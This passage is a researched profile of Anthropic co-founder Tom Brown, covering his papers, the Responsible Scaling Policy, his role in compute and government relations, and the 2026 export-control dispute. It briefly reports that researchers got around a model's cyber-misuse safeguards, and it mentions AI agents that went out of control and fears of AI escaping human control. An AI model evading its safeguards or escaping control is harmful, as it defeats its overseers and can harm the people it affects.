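Brown also co-wrote a paper that suggests some safety research doesn't need a frontier lab. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and removed every component except attention, which moves information from one token to another. The two-layer models contained "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "Tom Brown" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Brown" more likely after the next "Tom". This was among the most useful early results on how language models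 work, and a university could have afforded the research. Testing whether induction heads mattered in practice took larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found signs of the same mechanism in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the evidence that it causes few-shot learning was strong only in the small ones.

Brown's other Anthropic papers from 2021 to 2023 include *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*.

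### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main attempt to set an example is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Dario Amodei says that he and Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper on human preferences, first discussed the idea in late 2022. They considered capping model size until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed odd, so they moved to a series of thresholds, with tests at each one and stricter safeguards above it. They also thought rivals would be less likely to adopt a scheme from one company, so Christiano worked it out independently and announced it, and Anthropic published its own version soon afterwards, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed itself to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

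In the co-founders' conversation, Brown compares the policy to the US Constitution. He says Americans don't expect their country to go badly wrong, partly because everyone would be angry if someone violated the Constitution. He calls the RSP "the holy document for Anthropic" and thinks it deserves many drafts. It also helps him in his work with outside companies, which often expect slower progress than Anthropic does, as he once did. He can tell them that extreme safety measures only start when models become much more powerful.

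The CEOInterviews.AI profile *Tom Brown* also credits him with saying that the RSP "creates healthy incentives", but time-stamped extracts in a forum post, *Anthropic leadership conversation*, attribute the remark to Chris Olah. Olah argued that every team has a reason to care about safety if a lack of progress on it will block the team's own work.

The post's writer says several times that such praise would be fair if the policy were stronger, and complains that Anthropic hadn't yet defined the safeguards for its higher levels. Jared Kaplan concedes part of this in the conversation, saying that setting the tests and thresholds had been much harder than he expected because there is a wide range in which nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

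Other companies followed, according to Dario Amodei, who says the three most prominent ones had similar policies within a few months. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. That is better evidence of influence, since a law also binds companies that didn't want to copy Anthropic. The founders' claim that rivals copied Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities is weaker. A commenter on the forum post, who had helped to start such tests, recalls all three leading companies beginning them in summer 2022. The commenter didn't think the idea came from Anthropic.

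### The charge that Anthropic speeds up the race

A new frontier lab adds competition, which gives every lab less time to be careful. Anthropic's founders had also helped start the race by building GPT-3. Safety research can make the competition worse, because much of it improves the product. RLHF, for example, made language models pleasant enough that millions of people wanted to use one. Amodei told Midha that even interpretability research often suggests ways to make models better or more efficient.

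By summer 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic had an early Claude running in Slack but didn't release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company says it chose to use the model for safety research. On Lightcone, Brown said they didn't know whether a launch would be good for the world and hadn't thought through how the company would do good, but that they also lacked the systems to serve a large number of users. He concludes that they waited too long to build those systems.

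For a time, the RSP gave Anthropic a good answer to the charge. The company would compete, but it would stop if its models became more dangerous than it could handle. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 without that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

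Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company had hoped the industry would come to agree on the risks, but that had not happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

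The argument is serious because a pause by one company would slow AI down very little and might cost that company its influence. But this was already clear in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The argument also gives a lab no point at which to stop, since some competitor will nearly always have weaker protections. And the race to the top depends on other companies believing in Anthropic's example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

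On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, launched the "MisAnthropic Statement". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The organisers also cite the February change. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter. The signers agree on little else. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists Nobel and Turing Award winners alongside Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster AI development.

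Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the three places where Brown had once thought of working, made a narrower criticism the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your rivals, but he is sure that anyone who does so must try everything possible to "change the circumstances" that force the choice. Soares accepts most of Anthropic's reasoning about competitors and asks what the company is doing to end the race, so pointing to competitors doesn't answer him.

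On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company is evidently still willing to delay releases, but its old policy required a pause in training, which is a bigger step.

Brown is not known to have replied to the statement or commented on the removal of the pause from a document he compared to the Constitution. He expected the document to go through many drafts, so he may see version 3.0 as another one. His closest answer to the charge about the race is his remark on Lightcone that founding Anthropic looks like a good choice in hindsight, but he gave no argument for it there.

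## What has he argued about compute and government at Anthropic?

Brown is Anthropic's Chief Compute Officer. Rahul Patil, who succeeded Sam McCandlish, is its chief technology officer, though some web pages give Brown that title. The division between the two jobs is unclear from outside, since Anthropic's announcement of Patil's appointment lists compute among his responsibilities. In July 2026 Tom Blomfield, who co-founded the digital bank Monzo and has no background in data centres, joined Brown's team. Constantin (2026), in *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic*, explains the choice by saying that compute is now a commercial problem as much as an engineering one.

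### Three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Brown said on the Lightcone podcast that compute is scarce, and using all three lets Anthropic take up more of the available capacity. He added that the chips suit different jobs, so Anthropic can train a model on one kind and serve customers on another.

Using three chip designs takes extra engineering time, because code that runs fast on one needs a lot of rework to run fast on another. Anthropic therefore has to split its performance engineers among the three. A company that bought only from Nvidia could put all of its performance engineers on the same problem.

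Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for five gigawatts of TPUs, and with SpaceX for graphics processors in its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Of the three agreements, only SpaceX's has a clear public price. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus puts it at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a rate at which Anthropic's entire first funding round of $124 million would pay for about three days.

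Spreading the orders also means that no single supplier can cut off all of Anthropic's compute. That matters because Google and SpaceX train competing models, and Amazon, which is also an investor, set off Anthropic's worst dispute with the US government.

### What Brown asked of the G20

On 2 September 2026, Brown appeared with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. IANS's *Build data centres to win AI race* (2026) reports that when Lutnick asked what infrastructure countries needed to benefit from AI, Brown said more data centres, which he called "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". He said there was a huge shortage of power and labour, and that governments could help by giving permits to build on land and then by finding enough construction workers. He thought the build-out was already bigger than that of the railways in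 the 1800s, and that any country that wanted to take part could.

He expected the gains to be reindustrialisation, driven by investment in physical things, and a larger supply of intellectual work from AI models, which he called "not quite people". He said a million times more cancer researchers would make progress "multiples faster", a fairly modest speed-up for that many researchers. He may have been allowing for the parts of medicine that thinking can't speed up, such as waiting to see whether patients recover.

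Brown also said that the economic value created by frontier labs was growing fourfold a year. IANS didn't report how he measured value, and he works for one of those labs. Even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to how much a country should build. Five years at that rate would multiply the value about a thousandfold, so the rate has to fall at some point, probably while a data centre approved in 2026 is still standing.

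His claim about cost is better supported. He said that access to a model comparable to the best one of a year earlier now cost roughly a twentieth as much. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling steeply every year, but the rate varies widely between benchmarks, so Brown's figure is believable for a particular model but won't hold for every kind of work.

The compute shortage Brown gives as a reason to build is consistent with his figures on falling prices, provided customers keep finding new uses for AI. If the same work needs a twentieth of the money each year, existing data centres should be able to do much more. But cheaper models attract more use, and many customers want the newest model. The scaling laws also give labs a reason to spend any savings on bigger training runs.

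### Jobs, taxes and the grid

Brown praised a post by President Trump in favour of data centres. *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They produce a ton of jobs. They produce taxes," and adding that newer designs "bring on more power to the grid". He also pointed to Anthropic's support for the administration's ratepayer pledge, which is meant to keep the cost of powering data centres off household electricity bills.

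Many people who live near the sites disagree. CNA's *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centers, but split on risk* (2026) notes that US communities were pushing back against new data centres while the executives spoke, and IANS mentions worries about energy, land and water. The claim about jobs is strongest for construction, where Brown says workers are short. A finished data centre employs few people for its size. The claim about taxes depends on the deal, because many US states offer data centres tax exemptions.

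The claim about the grid is true only where a developer builds more generating capacity than the site uses, or cuts the site's demand when everyone else's is high. Even then, the new power may pollute the air, which a pledge about bills doesn't address. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue over gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, saying they were running without the necessary permits. The site's owner, Elon Musk's company xAI, which later merged into SpaceX, said it was complying with the law.

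The reports of the G20 talk contain no warning from Brown about dangerous models. The closest he came was describing his friends' warning to explain his career. CNA's headline described the executives at the meeting as divided over risk, so the subject did come up. Brown's next major public appearance was on 29 September, on a panel with Musk and Jensen Huang at the launch of America.gov. His remarks got little coverage compared with the agreement that AI companies signed at the White House that day.

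### The export controls of June 2026

Brown was on stage with Lutnick largely because of events in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defence. Amazon's researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, while stressing that he was worried about every leading lab's models.

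The next day, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's account of the letter, says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

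Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with AI companies before they release frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A source told Axios that the government had tested Fable 5 under such an arrangement and explicitly approved its release. The administration says Anthropic had been slow to take the problem seriously, and called this "recklessness," as quoted in the Fox Business headline *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

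The technical dispute was about how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws, and that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

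Several documents record how the controls ended:

- On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models in a letter addressed to Brown, and the models returned the next day. The letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It also lets the Commerce Department bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, as another law firm explains in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).
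- Anthropic's own post of 30 June is more specific. The company promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with quick warnings about serious bypasses, joint research teams and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. It also promised to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

### Who did the negotiating?

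Almost everything reported about Brown's part in the talks comes from anonymous sources, and they disagree. On 24 June, Wired reported that the White House was now dealing with him instead of Dario Amodei. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic's White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track*, relays one person involved in the calls saying Brown was "not being a weirdo like Dario and can actually engage". A source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) denied that anyone had replaced Amodei, and said Brown was useful because he could go through the models' behaviour with government specialists line by line.

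Officials who disliked Amodei had a reason to say that things improved without him, and people close to Anthropic had a reason to protect their chief executive a few months before the company sold shares to the public. Axios also reported that Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on the first weekend of the dispute. Most of the technical work had not yet begun, which suggests that Brown was more than a technical adviser.

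The best documentary evidence is the address on the 30 June letter, which shows that Lutnick regarded Brown as the person to settle with, but not that Amodei had withdrawn. Spencer Fane takes it as a sign that the two sides had worked around the friction with Amodei. On the day of the letter, Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* that Anthropic had not hired a "Trump whisperer", unlike other technology companies. By September Brown was doing much the same job. Lutnick told Axios that week, "We trust Anthropic", and said this was because the company had done what the government asked.

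### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an agreement on "Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. Brown and Amodei both attended. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Several of the executives present had called for slower development after incidents in which AI agents went out of control, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026).

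Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*) objects that the companies can decide how far their own oversight goes. The vice president defended the approach, saying that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

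A government task force has since started work, in October, and told the labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The government's own testers may also be less independent than they are supposed to be. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

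"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on the companies. In June, the other five signatories had seen the government force Anthropic to take its best models offline within hours. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of such orders makes a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. This is a bad way to compel companies, because no published rule specifies what would trigger an order and a company has no right to a hearing. Whether officials trust a lab then matters more than how safe it is, which makes someone like Brown very valuable to his employer.

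In June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's post on the end of the controls called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to every frontier developer. The June order blocked a release without such a process, and the September accord created no legal power to block releases.

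### Does his message differ from Amodei's?

Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that the *Wall Street Journal* called Brown a Republican in an October 2026 profile and reported that he privately describes himself as an ally of the party. His federal donations from 2016 to 2022 were small and went to Bernie Sanders and two Democrats, but in 2026 he gave $250,000 to a Republican Senate fund, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026).

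Brown talks about power stations, permits and growth, and praises the president's posts. He talks in public about the dangers of AI far less than Amodei does. Amodei has fought the Pentagon over how it may use Claude, and in 2026 he gave $1 million to a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

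So far, though, Brown hasn't publicly opposed any policy that Amodei supports. Anthropic's June commitments, which he helped negotiate, give the government more access to its models. Faster permits for data centres don't conflict with strict tests before a model's release, since permits affect how much compute exists and tests affect what a company may do with it. On the public record, the two men differ mainly in tone and in what they choose to talk about.

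That choice can still affect policy. Brown is one of the people best placed to explain what frontier models might do wrong, but he reportedly advised the G20 ministers on how to build more data centres. A minister who followed all of his advice would end up with more compute and no new safeguards. Brown may think that Amodei and others at Anthropic should make the case for safety, or that Lutnick's stage was the wrong place for it, but he hasn't said so.
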